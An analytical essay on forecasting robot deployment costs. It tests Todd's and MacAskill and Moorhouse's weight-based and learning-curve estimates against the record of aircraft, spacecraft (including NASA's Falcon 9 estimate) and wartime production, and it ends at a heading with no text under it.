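# How reliable weight-based and learning-curve cost models are for forecasting robot deployment

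## How robot forecasts turn weight and output into a date

Forecasts of robot deployment estimate when machines will do a large share of the physical work people are now paid to do. Most depend on cost, because few employers will buy a robot that costs more than the worker it replaces. No one has yet made general-purpose robots in large numbers, so they have no settled price, and many forecasters rely on two simple rules. One estimates a machine's cost from its weight. The other, the learning curve, says that unit cost (what the maker spends on one machine) falls as cumulative output (all units made so far) grows. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern in 1936, and US government cost analysts still use both rules to budget for aircraft and satellites not yet built.

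Widespread deployment means robots doing a substantial share of paid physical work, so sales figures alone can mislead. Denain and Rivière (2026), writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that about 16,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025. They judge that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, since the robots could do little useful work.

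### Todd's estimate

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025) examines how fast robots could become a major part of the workforce once they can do many physical jobs. Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses both the weight-based and learning-curve rules in a short calculation and presents his numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates.

He starts from a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000, at an output of perhaps 10,000 a year. The cost of solar power fell about 20% with every doubling of production. Other industries range from 5% to 40%, so Todd takes 20% as a reasonable middle. A thousandfold rise in production is ten doublings, which gives

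$100,000 × 0.8^10 ≈ $10,700.

Todd rounds this to $10,000, about what it costs to make a car. A humanoid uses about a tenth of the materials of a car by weight, so he thinks it plausible that the cost of a robot could eventually fall another tenfold, to $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 because the parts for fine motor control may stay hard to make.

To estimate an hourly cost, Todd spreads the purchase price over three years of continuous use, about 26,300 hours. A $10,000 robot then costs about 40 cents an hour and a $2,000 robot about 8 cents. Annual maintenance at a third of the purchase price doubles both figures, and electricity adds 3 cents. Running the AI software might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year, which would cut that to between one and two cents after six years. The total would then be roughly 80 cents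 an hour for the $10,000 robot and 20 cents for the $2,000 one. Since workers in rich countries cost 10 to 100 times more, Todd expects demand to reach about a billion robots a year.

His last step asks who could build that many. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, car factories handle 135 billion kg. If converted factories could turn out half that weight as robots of 80 kg, they would make

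135 billion × 0.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year.

Todd puts this at about a billion a year and thinks industry might reach that in under five years. Without the car factories, going from 10,000 a year to a billion would take about 17 years even if output doubled every year.

The forecast has five steps: cost from weight, cost from output, cost per useful hour, demand, and production capacity. Todd uses weight both to price the robot and to estimate how many robots a car factory could make. A useful hour is an hour of robot work adjusted for speed, failures and human help, so that it can be compared with an hour of human work. Todd's figures are for an hour of running time, so the cost per useful hour would be twice as high for a robot that works at half a person's speed.

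### The two formulas

A cost estimating relationship is an equation fitted to past projects that predicts cost from a few features of the design, most often its weight. It can be as crude as a price per pound or as elaborate as a regression on several variables, according to GAO's *Cost Estimating Methods*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025), in its *Cost Estimating Guide*, lists a power law among the two most common forms. With weight as the input it reads

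C = aW^b

where C is cost, W is weight, and the analyst chooses a and b to fit the data. Suppose a is $1,000 and b is 0.8 (both invented for illustration). An 80 kg machine then costs about $33,300 and a 160 kg machine about $58,000. Doubling the weight raises the cost by 74%, so the heavier machine is cheaper per kilogram.

Todd's assumption that a machine with a tenth of a car's material costs a tenth as much is the special case in which b equals 1 and the data consist of one product. A $10,000 car weighing 1,500 kg costs about $6.70 per kilogram, so a 150 kg machine would cost $1,000. If b were 0.8, the machine would cost about $1,600. GAO would call this an analogy. It warns that an analogy relies on a single data point, and that an analyst needs a compelling scientific or engineering reason to assume that cost rises in strict proportion to anything.

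Cost equations can also mislead outside the range of the data they were fitted to. GAO gives the example of an equation for the cost of setting up an office site, fitted to sites with 7 to 47 workstations. For a site with no workstations, it still gives a cost of $82,800. An 80 kg robot weighs about a twentieth as much as Todd's car and has far more joints per kilogram. Models fitted to many machines at least show how widely costs vary at a given weight, which a single car cannot.

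The learning curve has the same mathematical shape, with the number of units in place of weight:

C(X) = C(1) × X^(−b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit and C(X) the cost of unit number X. The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output, is 1 − 2^(−b). In GAO's example, the first unit takes 1,000 hours of labour and the learning rate is 10%, so the second takes 900 hours, the fourth 810 and the eighth 729. The exponent b is 0.152. Cost engineers call this a 90% curve because 90% of the unit cost remains after each doubling. Todd's 20% learning rate corresponds to an exponent of 0.322. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), a study of launch costs, gives a similar exponent for rockets of 0.34, or a learning rate of about 21%.

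A forecaster can start from any known pair of cost and cumulative output, such as today's $100,000 and the number of robots built so far, without knowing what the first unit cost.

GAO advises analysts to apply the learning-curve formula where production is continuous, the work involves much manual labour and complex processes, and technology changes little between production lots. It adds that automated tasks yield less learning. Humanoid designs still change from one generation to the next, so they do not currently meet the condition on technology.

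### Annual or cumulative output

Todd applies his 20% to growth in yearly production, but the learning curve uses cumulative output. His number is based on solar panels, whose price fell 20% for each doubling of cumulative installed capacity, according to Our World in Data.

How much this slip matters depends on how production grows. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) treats Wright's law and Goddard's law as rival hypotheses. Wright's law ties cost to cumulative output, assuming that makers learn from everything they have made, while Goddard's law ties cost to annual output, assuming that savings come from scale alone. As long as production grows exponentially, cumulative output grows at the same rate as annual output, so the two laws give the same answer.

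Todd's version and the learning curve give different costs when output jumps suddenly. If makers have built 100,000 robots so far and raise annual output from 10,000 to 10 million within a year, the cost in Todd's version drops to $10,700 at once. On the learning curve, the robot still costs about $22,600, because cumulative output has risen only about a hundredfold, or 6.7 doublings. Makers would need roughly nine more years at 10 million a year to bring the cost down to $10,700. Part of Todd's immediate drop could still be real, because a faster production rate spreads fixed costs over more units, a saving that GAO treats separately from learning.

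William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, credit Todd and redo the sum with cumulative output. They assume that makers have built 100,000 humanoids so far and that this total grows 100,000-fold. That is 16.6 doublings, and

0.8^16.6 ≈ 0.025,

a fall of 97.5%. A $100,000 robot would end up at about $2,500, which is close to the $2,000 Todd reached by way of the car.

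This version is the better one, but its link between cumulative and annual output is weak. MacAskill and Moorhouse match their 16.6 doublings, which mean ten billion robots built in all, to an annual output of one billion. Cumulative output stays at ten times annual output only if production grows about 10% a year, and at that pace reaching a billion a year takes about 120 years. If production doubled every year instead, the world would reach a billion a year with only about two billion robots built. That is 14.3 doublings, and the cost would be about $4,100.

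The starting total is also uncertain. Records of a technology's early output are seldom complete, so Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate the missing output by dividing the first recorded year's output by its growth rate. Denain and Rivière have humanoid output doubling every six months, or growing 300% a year. Dividing their 2025 output of 16,000 robots by 3 gives about 5,000 built before 2025 and about 21,000 by the end of it, a fifth of the number MacAskill and Moorhouse assume. A smaller starting total makes later doublings come sooner. From 21,000, ten billion robots is almost 19 doublings away, and the final cost is about $1,500.

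These corrections change the result by a factor of about two, and the choice of learning rate changes it much more. The table shows what the $100,000 robot would cost after Todd's ten doublings and after MacAskill and Moorhouse's 16.6, using learning rates from Todd's 5–40% range.

| Learning rate | Cost after 10 doublings | Cost after 16.6 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 | $42,700 |
| 10% | $34,900 | $17,400 |
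| 20% | $10,700 | $2,500 |
| 30% | $2,800 | $270 |
| 40% | $600 | $21 |

The bottom right figure, $21, is absurd because it would not cover the cost of the robot's metal. The formula has no minimum cost and no limit on how far a forecaster can extrapolate it. The top row is just as much of a problem for anyone who expects cheap robots.

No one can yet narrow the range with data on robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), another learning-curve forecast, says that trustworthy data on robots do not exist and uses data from related sectors instead. In energy industries, cost halves after between 2 and 10 doublings, which means learning rates from 29% down to 7%. The only robot-specific figure it lists, from the investment firm ARK Invest, is that cost halves with every doubling, but ARK Invest does not provide the raw data.

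### From a cost to a date

A learning curve gives the cost at a certain level of output, but not the year in which makers will reach that level. Nagy and colleagues point out that a forecast based on production also needs a forecast of production over time. For robots, that second forecast is circular because output depends on demand, demand depends on cost, and cost depends on output.

Todd avoids the circularity by assuming that demand is nearly unlimited, so factory capacity determines how fast output grows. He forecasts under five years if car factories can switch to making robots, and about 17 years, with output doubling annually, if they cannot. Denain and Rivière also assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks, but they estimate output of 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after demand surges, at most a hundredth of Todd's figure.

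Either way, the forecast period begins only when robots can do the work. Todd says he is considering "a scenario in which robots can truly substitute for human jobs", and he expects lower demand if performance is poor, as he thinks likely at first. When he wrote, he judged that robots barely had the dexterity of a toddler. MacAskill and Moorhouse name two main barriers, control and cost, and expect progress in AI to remove the first. A calendar date for widespread deployment is thus the year in which robots become capable plus the years needed to make enough of them. The cost rules based on weight and cumulative output have no bearing on control, so they help estimate only the second part. A ten-year error in the first part would shift the deployment date by ten years.

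### What counts as reliable

A forecasting method has small bias if, across many products, its forecasts are too high about as often as they are too low. Bias matters here because errors at each step of the forecast multiply. A robot that costs twice the forecast and works at half the assumed speed costs four times as much per unit of work.

A good forecast also has an accurate error range. If a forecaster gives 90% ranges, outcomes should fall inside them about nine times in ten. DoD reminds its analysts that a single figure is "just one result from a range of possible outcomes" and recommends statistical prediction intervals to show how wide the range is. Lafond and colleagues observe that forecasters mostly use learning curves to make single-figure predictions and neglect the uncertainty. Todd's $10,700 is a single-figure prediction, although his 5–40% would have allowed a range.

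The hardest requirement for a model is to predict cases that were not used to build it. An equation with two free constants will fit almost any short run of falling costs. GAO has analysts check a cost estimating relationship against a different data set from the one that produced it. For learning curves, the equivalent is a hindcast, which makes a forecast using only data available at a past date and compares it with what followed. Even a good hindcast can make the method look more reliable than it is. Lafond and colleagues' hindcasts use the output that makers actually went on to produce, so they test the link from output to cost but not the guess about future output that a robot forecaster also has to make.

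## Weight-based cost models and the Falcon 9 estimate

Military aircraft provide the longest record of weight-based cost forecasting. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its early work for the US Air Force, published its first cost model for airframes (aircraft without their engines and electronics) in 1966. Large, Campbell and Cates (1976), in *Parametric Equations for Estimating Aircraft Airframe Costs*, reported that weight and speed explained differences in cost better than any other objective measure. Engineering students still learn a later version of the model, which estimates an aircraft's cost from its empty weight, its top speed and the number built (Virginia Tech, *Cost Considerations*, 2024).

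### Fitting an equation to past aircraft

An analyst begins by collecting finished projects, then has to drop most of them because they lack data. *Cost Estimating Relationships for Recurring T100 Flyaway Costs* (Rojo, White and colleagues, 2023) started with 516 types of US military aircraft that had weight records, but only 187 of these also had cost data, and only 82 had engine costs as well.

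The analyst then makes the costs comparable. Rojo and colleagues convert them to 2021 dollars with a price index for aerospace products. They also fit a learning curve to each aircraft's production lots and use it to estimate the cost of the hundredth aircraft, so a type with 50 units can be compared with one with 2,000.

RAND's equations are power laws like C = aW^b. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line,

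log C = log a + b log W

and the analyst can find a and b with ordinary line-fitting. Working in logarithms also makes the errors proportional, so a 30% miss on a small trainer counts as much as a 30% miss on a bomber.

RAND fitted a separate equation to each kind of cost. Large (1977), in *A Comparison of Cost Models for Fighter Aircraft*, prints one for factory labour, from a RAND model called DAPCA III:

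H = 0.35 × W^0.79 × S^0.42

H is the number of hours, in thousands, needed to build the first 100 aircraft. W is the airframe's weight in pounds, and S is its top speed in knots. For a 10,000 lb airframe that flies at 1,000 knots, the equation gives 9.2 million hours. Doubling the weight increases the hours by 73%.

The standard error, a measure of how far the 25 aircraft in the sample lie from the fitted line, is +40% and −29%. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of similar aircraft will fall within that range, here 6.5 to 12.9 million hours. About 95% will fall between 4.7 and 18 million hours, or between half and twice the estimate. Some of the other equations have larger errors, such as the one for factory labour on mock-ups and test articles during development, which has a standard error of +106% and −52%.

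Analysts often quote R², the share of the variation in past costs that an equation accounts for, but it can make a model look more accurate than it is. Rojo and colleagues' equation for use early in a programme has an R² of 0.89. Their statistics imply a typical error of about $21 million per aircraft, yet the median aircraft in the sample cost $27 million. An error that large makes the equation nearly useless for a cheap training aircraft, though it is still informative about a $200 million bomber.

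The equation also gives weight a modest role. Each extra pound adds $337, but stealth technology adds $93 million, and Rojo and colleagues attribute only 22% of the equation's total effect to weight. The most influential variable identifies a group of seven very heavy four-engined aircraft, which they noticed as a cluster on a scatter plot. The group's lower limit is an empty weight of 162,000 lb, and its lightest member weighs 162,228 lb. The estimated cost of an aircraft just above the limit is $91 million higher than that of one just below it. A variable defined around outliers in the data will improve the equation's fit to that data, but it may not improve predictions for new aircraft.

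### RAND's equations against four fighters

Large compared several versions of the RAND equations with the costs of four fighters. DAPCA III's estimates were 15% too low for the F-4, 16% too low for the F-111, 11% too high for the F-14 and 10% too low for the F-15. The F-15 is the most useful test of the four because RAND had not used it to fit DAPCA III, and an error of 10% is a good result for such a test.

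The comparison makes the model look more accurate than it is, for three reasons. Large applied the same hourly rates to every company's hours, although the real rates differed substantially. He also used the known weights and speeds of existing aircraft, whereas an early forecast must rely on planned values. Finally, errors in the parts partly cancelled in the total. For the F-15, the model underestimated quality control by 41% and overestimated tooling by 18%.

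RAND also tried adding the date of first flight to capture trends in materials and manufacturing. That version overestimated the F-14's materials by 24% and the F-15's by 22%, compared with errors of 8% and 6% without the date. The trend fitted the older aircraft, but extending it to newer ones made the estimates worse.

Large found that equations fitted only to fighters predicted fighter costs no better than equations fitted to fighters, tankers and cargo aircraft together. The fighter-only equations missed total cost by an average of 14%, and the mixed ones by 12% or 13%.

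Hess and Romanoff (1987), in *Aircraft Airframe Cost Estimating Relationships*, fitted cost equations again, using 34 aircraft that first flew between 1948 and 1978. For fighters, they chose an equation with weight as its only variable. They had only eight bombers and transports, and could not find an acceptable equation for them in any category of cost. For these aircraft, they advised analysts to use the equations fitted to the full sample or to reason by analogy with a single similar aircraft.

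A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters use to predict a new one. Narrowing it makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. For cheap humanoids, the narrowest class is empty, because no one has yet mass-produced one.

### What weight stands in for

A heavier aircraft usually has more parts and material and takes more hours to assemble, so weight predicts cost among machines that similar firms make in similar ways. Andy Prince, a NASA cost analyst, warns in *The Dangers of Parametrics* against calling weight a "cost driver", because it tracks cost without causing it. Cutting weight can even raise cost if designers have to switch to exotic materials or miniaturise the electronics. A designer who pays extra for light, strong arms would end up with a lighter but more expensive robot, contrary to Todd's rule, under which a machine with a tenth of the material costs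 a tenth as much.

Rojo and colleagues' results suggest that weight is partly a proxy for design difficulty. When they added each aircraft's development cost as a candidate variable, weight, speed and stealth all dropped out of the equation. An equation using only development cost and whether the aircraft belonged to the heavy four-engined group had an R² of 0.88 across 59 aircraft.

Spacecraft costs can be only loosely related to weight. Prince plots cost against mass for one type of spacecraft subsystem, with 65 data points, and gets an R² of 0.52. His regression figures imply a standard error of a factor of about 3.2, so two thirds of actual costs would fall between a third and three times the estimate. For factory labour on airframes, the corresponding factor was 1.4. Prince attributes much of the scatter in space data to custom designs and to small, specialised suppliers who do a lot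 of work by hand.

Estimators usually deal with such scatter by adding ratings for complexity, management or heritage (how much of a design comes from earlier projects). When Prince sorts the 65 subsystems into eight categories of "new design", from 100% new to 5% new, R² jumps to 0.92. He gets almost the same fit when he replaces the percentages with the numbers 8 to 1, and concludes that the rated model has "no more predictive power than a simple mass-based model".

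That conclusion goes too far, because both scales put the subsystems in the same order and would fit about equally well even if the rating measured something real. Prince's concern about judgement is more convincing. In his equation, moving a design from the 64% category to the 43% category cuts the estimate by 42%, and the analyst chooses the category by opinion. When rating a finished spacecraft, the analyst may already know whether it turned out expensive. Even with the ratings, the standard error is +59% and −37%.

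Weight-based estimates also depend on which parts of the system the weight is in. In 2004, two teams used weight to estimate the cost of AEHF, a US military communications satellite. GAO reports that the programme office expected ten times the capacity of the previous satellite at half the weight and half the cost, and estimated $6 billion. An independent Pentagon team estimated $8.7 billion. The satellite's weight had more than doubled since the programme began. The Air Force attributed the increase to the structure, but the contractor's data showed that most of it was in the payload, which costs far more per kilogram.

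A humanoid raises the same problem, because much of its weight is motors, gearboxes, batteries and electronics, and a price per kilogram from cars or aircraft averages over a very different mixture of parts. Rojo and colleagues' equation, like GAO's office-site equation, gives nonsense outside its data. The lightest aircraft in their sample weighs about a tonne, and their equation gives a cost of minus $89 million for an 80 kg robot that walks at 3 knots.

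### Estimating a rocket that had already flown

The best-known failure of a weight-based model is NASA's estimate of the development cost of the Falcon 9, a rocket built by the private company SpaceX. NASA used the NASA-Air Force Cost Model, or NAFCOM. According to McAfee, Culver and Naderi (2011), in *NASA Air Force Cost Model (NAFCOM)*, the model's database began in 1990 as a printed collection of 65 data points and had grown to 149 missions by 2011, all of them NASA or Air Force projects and none of them commercial. Users can estimate from weight alone or add technical and management inputs.

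NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) contains two rounds of estimates. NASA made the first in late 2010, when the rocket had already flown, and the second after its staff visited SpaceX's factory. The table gives development costs, including test rockets. The estimates are in 2010 dollars.

| | NASA-style project | Commercial project |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
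| Estimate after the factory visit | $1,383 million | $443 million |
| SpaceX's reported cost | no such project | about $300 million, or $390 million with Falcon 1 |

(The line items in NASA's table for the first commercial estimate add up to $1,659 million, so the published total may contain a slip.)

Falcon 1 was SpaceX's earlier, smaller rocket, and some of the work on it carried over to Falcon 9. NASA verified SpaceX's figures, according to the agency's *Commercial Market Assessment for Crew and Cargo Systems* (2011), which Zapata quotes in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*. The first commercial estimate was 5.7 times the cost of Falcon 9, or 4.3 times the cost of the two rockets together.

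Both first-round estimates assumed a vehicle weighing 45,600 lb (about 20,700 kg). They differ by more than a factor of two because NASA changed the settings that describe how an organisation works. NASA found it hard to say exactly why SpaceX had spent so much less. SpaceX pointed to a smaller workforce, less infrastructure and fewer outside suppliers. It estimated that each dollar of outsourced work cost $3 to $5 once subcontractors had added overhead and profit.

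After the factory visit, the total weight fell by only 14 lb, but the NASA-style estimate fell by 65% and the commercial one by 74%, even though both now included two test rockets instead of one. NASA had learned that SpaceX reused more of Falcon 1 and bought more off-the-shelf hardware than the first inputs assumed. The first inputs had also counted some structural weight as electronics and treated a composite section between the stages as metal. Assigning weight to the wrong categories had helped produce an estimate several times too high, even though the total weight was nearly correct.

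Of the remaining difference between $1,383 million and $443 million, $483 million is the contractor's fee, programme support and contingency, which only the NASA-style figure includes. The other $457 million comes from settings for factors such as government oversight, the stability of requirements and the efficiency of the team.

### Prediction and fitting after the fact

McAfee and colleagues report that the commercial estimate came within 13% of the cost under the Space Act Agreement, the type of partnership through which NASA funded SpaceX. The $443 million estimate exceeds the $390 million cost of Falcon 1 and Falcon 9 combined by about that much. But the revised inputs lower the estimate to allow for what SpaceX had inherited from Falcon 1, so Falcon 9's own cost is a fairer comparison. SpaceX told SpaceNews that developing Falcon 9 from a blank sheet to its first launch cost just over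 $300 million. Removing one of the two test rockets from NASA's estimate leaves about $370 million, roughly a quarter above SpaceX's figure.

An error of a quarter would be excellent for a forecast, but NASA already knew the actual cost when it made this estimate. Its market assessment had published that cost in April 2011, and the revised figures appeared that August. The corrections may all have been justified, but an analyst who knows the right answer has more reason to look for mistakes while the result is far off than once it is close. Prince describes this habit of checking unexpected results rigorously and giving expected ones little scrutiny. The $1,695 million figure is the closest thing to a prediction here, and it was off by a factor of four to six.

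The NASA-style estimates are impossible to check because NASA never built a Falcon 9. Zapata's 2017 comparison still uses the original estimate of $3,977 million and describes SpaceX's cost as about ten times lower, although NASA had cut that estimate to $1,383 million in 2011.

The Falcon 9 comparison is also subject to selection bias, because the rocket drew attention by succeeding. NASA funded Rocketplane Kistler under the same cargo programme, but that company did not get past the early stage. A fair reference class for commercial rockets would include the money spent on attempts like that. The Falcon 9 result shows that an unusual firm can spend a fraction of what a model fitted to government projects predicts, but it is weak evidence about what the average new firm will spend, in rockets or in robots.

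### Cost and weight growth

More often, aerospace cost estimates are too low. Prince puts average cost growth on space and high-technology projects at around 50%, based on his own analysis of NASA and Defense Department data and an earlier one by the cost analyst Christian Smart. Estimators typically add a reserve of only 30% or 35%. Prince describes one NASA project whose estimate rose by a factor of almost 2.5 in a little over two years.

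These averages include the effects of design changes and budgets that were optimistic from the start, as well as errors in the weight equations. Weight growth also contributes, because early estimates use the planned weight and machines tend to get heavier during development. In Prince's spacecraft equation, cost rises with weight to the power 0.78, so doubling the weight, as happened on AEHF, would raise cost by about 72%. Cost growth of 50% would require a weight increase of about 68%.

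NAFCOM's developers have tested the model in a way that leaves this problem out. McAfee and colleagues re-estimated the costs of 16 past projects, including stages of the Saturn V moon rocket and the Space Shuttle orbiter, and found that errors shrank with each new version of the software. But they took the projects from NAFCOM's own database and used their final technical data. The test therefore measures how well the model fits the data it was built on when the final weight is known. A hindcast would estimate each project's cost with a model fitted without that project, using the weight its designers had planned at the start.

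Prince describes a model that seemed sound but proved misleading during a live project. He fitted cost to weight for nine space systems and added a variable for whether each was developed before or after 1970. The model used no subjective ratings, and the added variable greatly improved the fit. Early estimates for a new system lay above the post-1970 line, so they looked cautious, but later estimates climbed towards the more expensive pre-1970 line. When Prince examined the nine systems individually, he found that the three cheapest had borrowed heavily from an earlier system. The new system's cost was moving towards that of the two systems closest to it in size and function.

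This record may apply only partly to robots. As Zapata explains, the customer pays for overruns under the cost-plus contracts common in government aerospace. A company that sells robots at a list price pays for its own overruns, so it has a stronger incentive to control them. That incentive doesn't prevent weight growth, because a robot that needs bigger motors to lift useful loads will be heavier whoever pays.

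### Estimators' remedies

Cost analysts have proposed several remedies for these weaknesses. One is to give more influence to the past projects that most resemble the new one. *Statistical Foundations of Adaptive Cost-Estimating Relationships* (Book, Broder and Feldman, 2011) demonstrates this on 19 projects with a single cost variable, which could be weight or power. The ordinary fitted line fits poorly, with a standard error of about 34,300 in the units of the data. Refitting the line for a new project with a value of 800, and giving more influence to past projects with values closer to 800, reduces the standard error to about 3,100.

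Most of that improvement comes from a single project, which has a value of 789.9 and carries 83% of the total weighting, so the adaptive equation is close to an analogy with that one project. The next nearest project has a value of 826.1 and cost almost twice as much. At a value of 300, where costs vary widely, the same technique raises the standard error to about 54,600. The method shows more clearly where the data are informative, but it cannot make up for gaps in the data.

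Another remedy is to estimate components instead of whole machines. Smart and Sick (2023), in *Unprecedented Accurate Estimating in the Hypersonics Era*, recommend this for hypersonic aircraft and missiles, which have almost no comparable predecessors. A new vehicle's landing gear may still resemble a fighter's, and its electronics may resemble a cruise missile's. They say the approach has worked on several advanced US programmes. The earlier *Cost Analysis as Applied to Aircraft Synthesis* proposed building up an aircraft's cost from its spars, frames and panels, because the techniques of the time took little account of materials and construction methods.

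Estimating by component helps when the errors in different parts are independent and cancel, as they partly did for the F-15, but not when all the parts share an error. NASA's Falcon 9 model already distinguished structures from electronics, but its database held only government projects, which biased the whole estimate. The method looks more promising for robots because many motors, batteries and sensors have market prices. Forecasters still have to estimate what it will cost a future factory to make the parts that have no market price yet.

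The last remedy is to publish a range, though Prince's figures show how wide it can be. If NASA had put a 95% range around its $1,695 million estimate, using the scatter in Prince's spacecraft equation with design ratings, the range would have run from about $670 million to $4.3 billion, and SpaceX's $300 million would have fallen outside it. Using the scatter from weight alone, the range would have been $170 million to $17 billion, which includes SpaceX's figure but is too wide to plan with.

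If Todd's $1,000 estimate for a robot, which he derived from the weight of a car, had the same scatter, the actual cost would have a two-thirds chance of falling between about $310 and $3,200 and a 95% chance of falling between about $100 and $10,000. The ranges would be wider if robots differed from cars more than spacecraft subsystems of the same type differ from each other.

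## Learning curves in aircraft production

Aircraft also provide the longest record for the learning curve. In 1922, Theodore Wright began studying how the cost of aircraft varied with the number built, and he published his results in 1936 (Colasuonno, 1967, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*).

### What Wright measured

Wright mainly measured labour. He found that the average hours per aircraft, taken over all the aircraft built so far, fell by a constant percentage each time the number built doubled. J. R. Crawford, working with data from the Second World War, later applied the same rule to the hours needed for each individual aircraft. Many manufacturers adopted Crawford's version, which is easy to confuse with Wright's. In Wright's version, a learning rate of 20% means that total hours grow in proportion to output raised to the power 0.678, so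 the latest aircraft takes only about 68% of the average hours. An analyst who mistakes the average for the hours needed for the next aircraft will overestimate them by almost half.

Wright found that material and overhead costs also fell with quantity, but total cost did not follow a single learning rate. His curve for total cost changed slope at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th aircraft. He assumed that the manufacturer made no major design changes during production.

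When the components of a product's cost fall at different rates, its learning curve flattens because the slower-falling components make up a growing share of the total. Suppose a $100,000 robot consists of $30,000 of assembly labour with a learning rate of 20% and $70,000 of bought parts with a learning rate of 5% (figures invented for illustration). After ten doublings of cumulative output, labour costs $3,200 and parts cost $41,900. The robot costs about $45,000, compared with $10,700 if Todd's 20% applied to everything, and its overall learning rate has fallen from 9.5% to about 6%.

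Parts makers learn from their own output. Colasuonno gives the example of a firm building its tenth four-engined aircraft with engines from a supplier that has already made forty. If a motor supplier already sells tens of millions of units to car makers, doubling robot production adds little to its experience. Parts made only for robots have more room to become cheaper.

### Forecasting wartime airframes

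The 20% learning rate became standard in the aircraft industry after the war. Billon (1960), in *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting*, attributes this to a study by Crawford and Straus of 118 wartime models, which found an average of 20.3%. Averages for fighters, bombers and transports ranged only from 21% to 23%, but individual models varied much more. A British analyst found rates from 15% to 25%, and a US government study concluded that 30% was more representative than 20%.

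The economist Armen Alchian tested how well such curves predict. RAND needed cost estimates for alternative weapon systems in 1948, and the wartime data revealed what Alchian (1963), in *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production*, calls the "potentially embarrassing error" of relating cost to the rate of output while ignoring the number of aircraft built. He finished the study by 1949 but could not publish it openly because it relied on classified data. It appeared in 1963, several years after the data were no longer secret.

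Alchian fitted learning curves to the US Army Air Forces' wartime records of labour hours at each factory. The curves matched the records closely, with correlations above 0.90 for sixty combinations of model and factory, but they were less accurate as forecasts. According to Colasuonno, an average curve for the whole industry, or for one type of aircraft, missed the labour needed for the first 1,000 aircraft by a weighted average of 25%. Curves fitted to a particular manufacturer's past performance still missed by 22%.

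An error of 25% is small compared with the one Alchian warned against. At a learning rate of 20%, the 1,000th aircraft takes less than half the hours of the 100th, so a planner who assumed constant hours after the 100th would overestimate the hours for the 1,000th by more than 100%. But Alchian's errors concern labour hours, which are only part of the cost of an aircraft. They also come from one industry making many similar products in wartime, which is much easier to forecast than a new kind of machine.

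Later work has found errors of a similar size. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2022), based on Johnstone's experience in military aircraft, cites work by Fox and colleagues that used early production lots to predict labour hours for later ones. The errors were about 25% in either direction, even under optimal conditions.

### Whether the curve flattens

Todd's forecast extends a constant learning rate over ten doublings, so it matters whether learning slows down. Alchian saw no sign that the decline in labour hours was ending, though he could not rule it out at much larger outputs. Billon notes that hours were still falling when Boeing had built 6,000 B-17 bombers. The B-17 is a useful case because the programme was too short for general technological progress to affect it much, as Mishina points out.

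Harold Asher, also at RAND, questioned the constant learning rate on mathematical grounds in 1956. A factory's total hours can follow a straight line on logarithmic scales only if every department has the same learning rate, and Asher's data on nine fighters showed that the departments' rates differed. The sum of the departments' hours began to level off at about the 125th aircraft. Extending the earlier trend from the 100th aircraft to the 1,000th would have produced an error of about 25%.

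Billon thought nine fighters too few to support that conclusion and pointed to the wartime record. His objection to the small sample is fair, but Asher's argument depends on differences between departments that also appear in other industries. Werner Hirsch found learning rates of about 13% for machining and 25% for assembly at a large machine builder. If each began with half the hours, machining would account for about four fifths of them after ten doublings of cumulative output, and the overall learning rate would have fallen from 19% to 15%. Continually adding better tools could have hidden such a gradual decline in the wartime factories.

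Johnstone describes a more pronounced S-shape. Hours fall slowly while engineers are changing the design, quickly in early production, and slowly again once the design and tools mature. In one example with invented data, the learning rate is about 26% for the first 100 units and 10% for the next 200. A forecaster who continued the first rate would underestimate the hours for the 300th unit by 26%.

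Costs can also fall steeply early on because production started badly. Convair's B-58, the first supersonic bomber, used bonded honeycomb panels that its factory struggled to make, so the first aircraft was very expensive and costs then fell rapidly. A Boeing study concluded that thorough planning and tooling make the first unit cheaper but leave less to improve, which lowers the learning rate. A forecaster therefore cannot safely combine one firm's low starting cost with another firm's high learning rate.

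### Liberty ships: learning or investment?

Economists have often cited the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel that the United States built during the Second World War, as a clear case of learning. Sixteen shipyards delivered 2,699 of them over four years (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that labour hours fell by 16% to 22% with each doubling of output.

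Peter Thompson used National Archives records to find out what else had changed. In an early version of the paper, Thompson (1997) linked rising output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to a large increase in capital equipment per worker and a higher risk of serious fractures that endangered the ships' crews. The published version, Thompson (2001), is milder. It concludes that estimates of learning are sensitive to whether capital is included and that the yards achieved part of the measured gain at the expense of quality.

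Equipment can inflate a learning rate because yards tend to add it as their cumulative output grows. Suppose experience alone cuts labour hours by 10% per doubling of output, and new equipment cuts the remaining hours by another 11% over the same period. An analyst who looks only at output will report a learning rate of about 20%. The yard also had to pay for the equipment, so its total cost fell by less than its labour hours did.

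Scale causes a similar problem. Billon reports a British comparison of two factories that made the same aircraft with similar equipment. One made about 15 a week and the other 55, and the larger factory needed half as many hours per aircraft. Experience could explain part of that gap, since the larger factory would also have built more aircraft, but the British analyst attributed the gap to greater specialisation and faster acquisition of skill.

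The fractures matter for forecasts of robot deployment, which depend on the cost of an hour of useful work. A manufacturer can make a robot cheaper by using weaker gears or skipping tests. If the robot then breaks down more often, the fall in its price overstates the fall in the cost of its work.

### The L-1011, a plane that became harder to build

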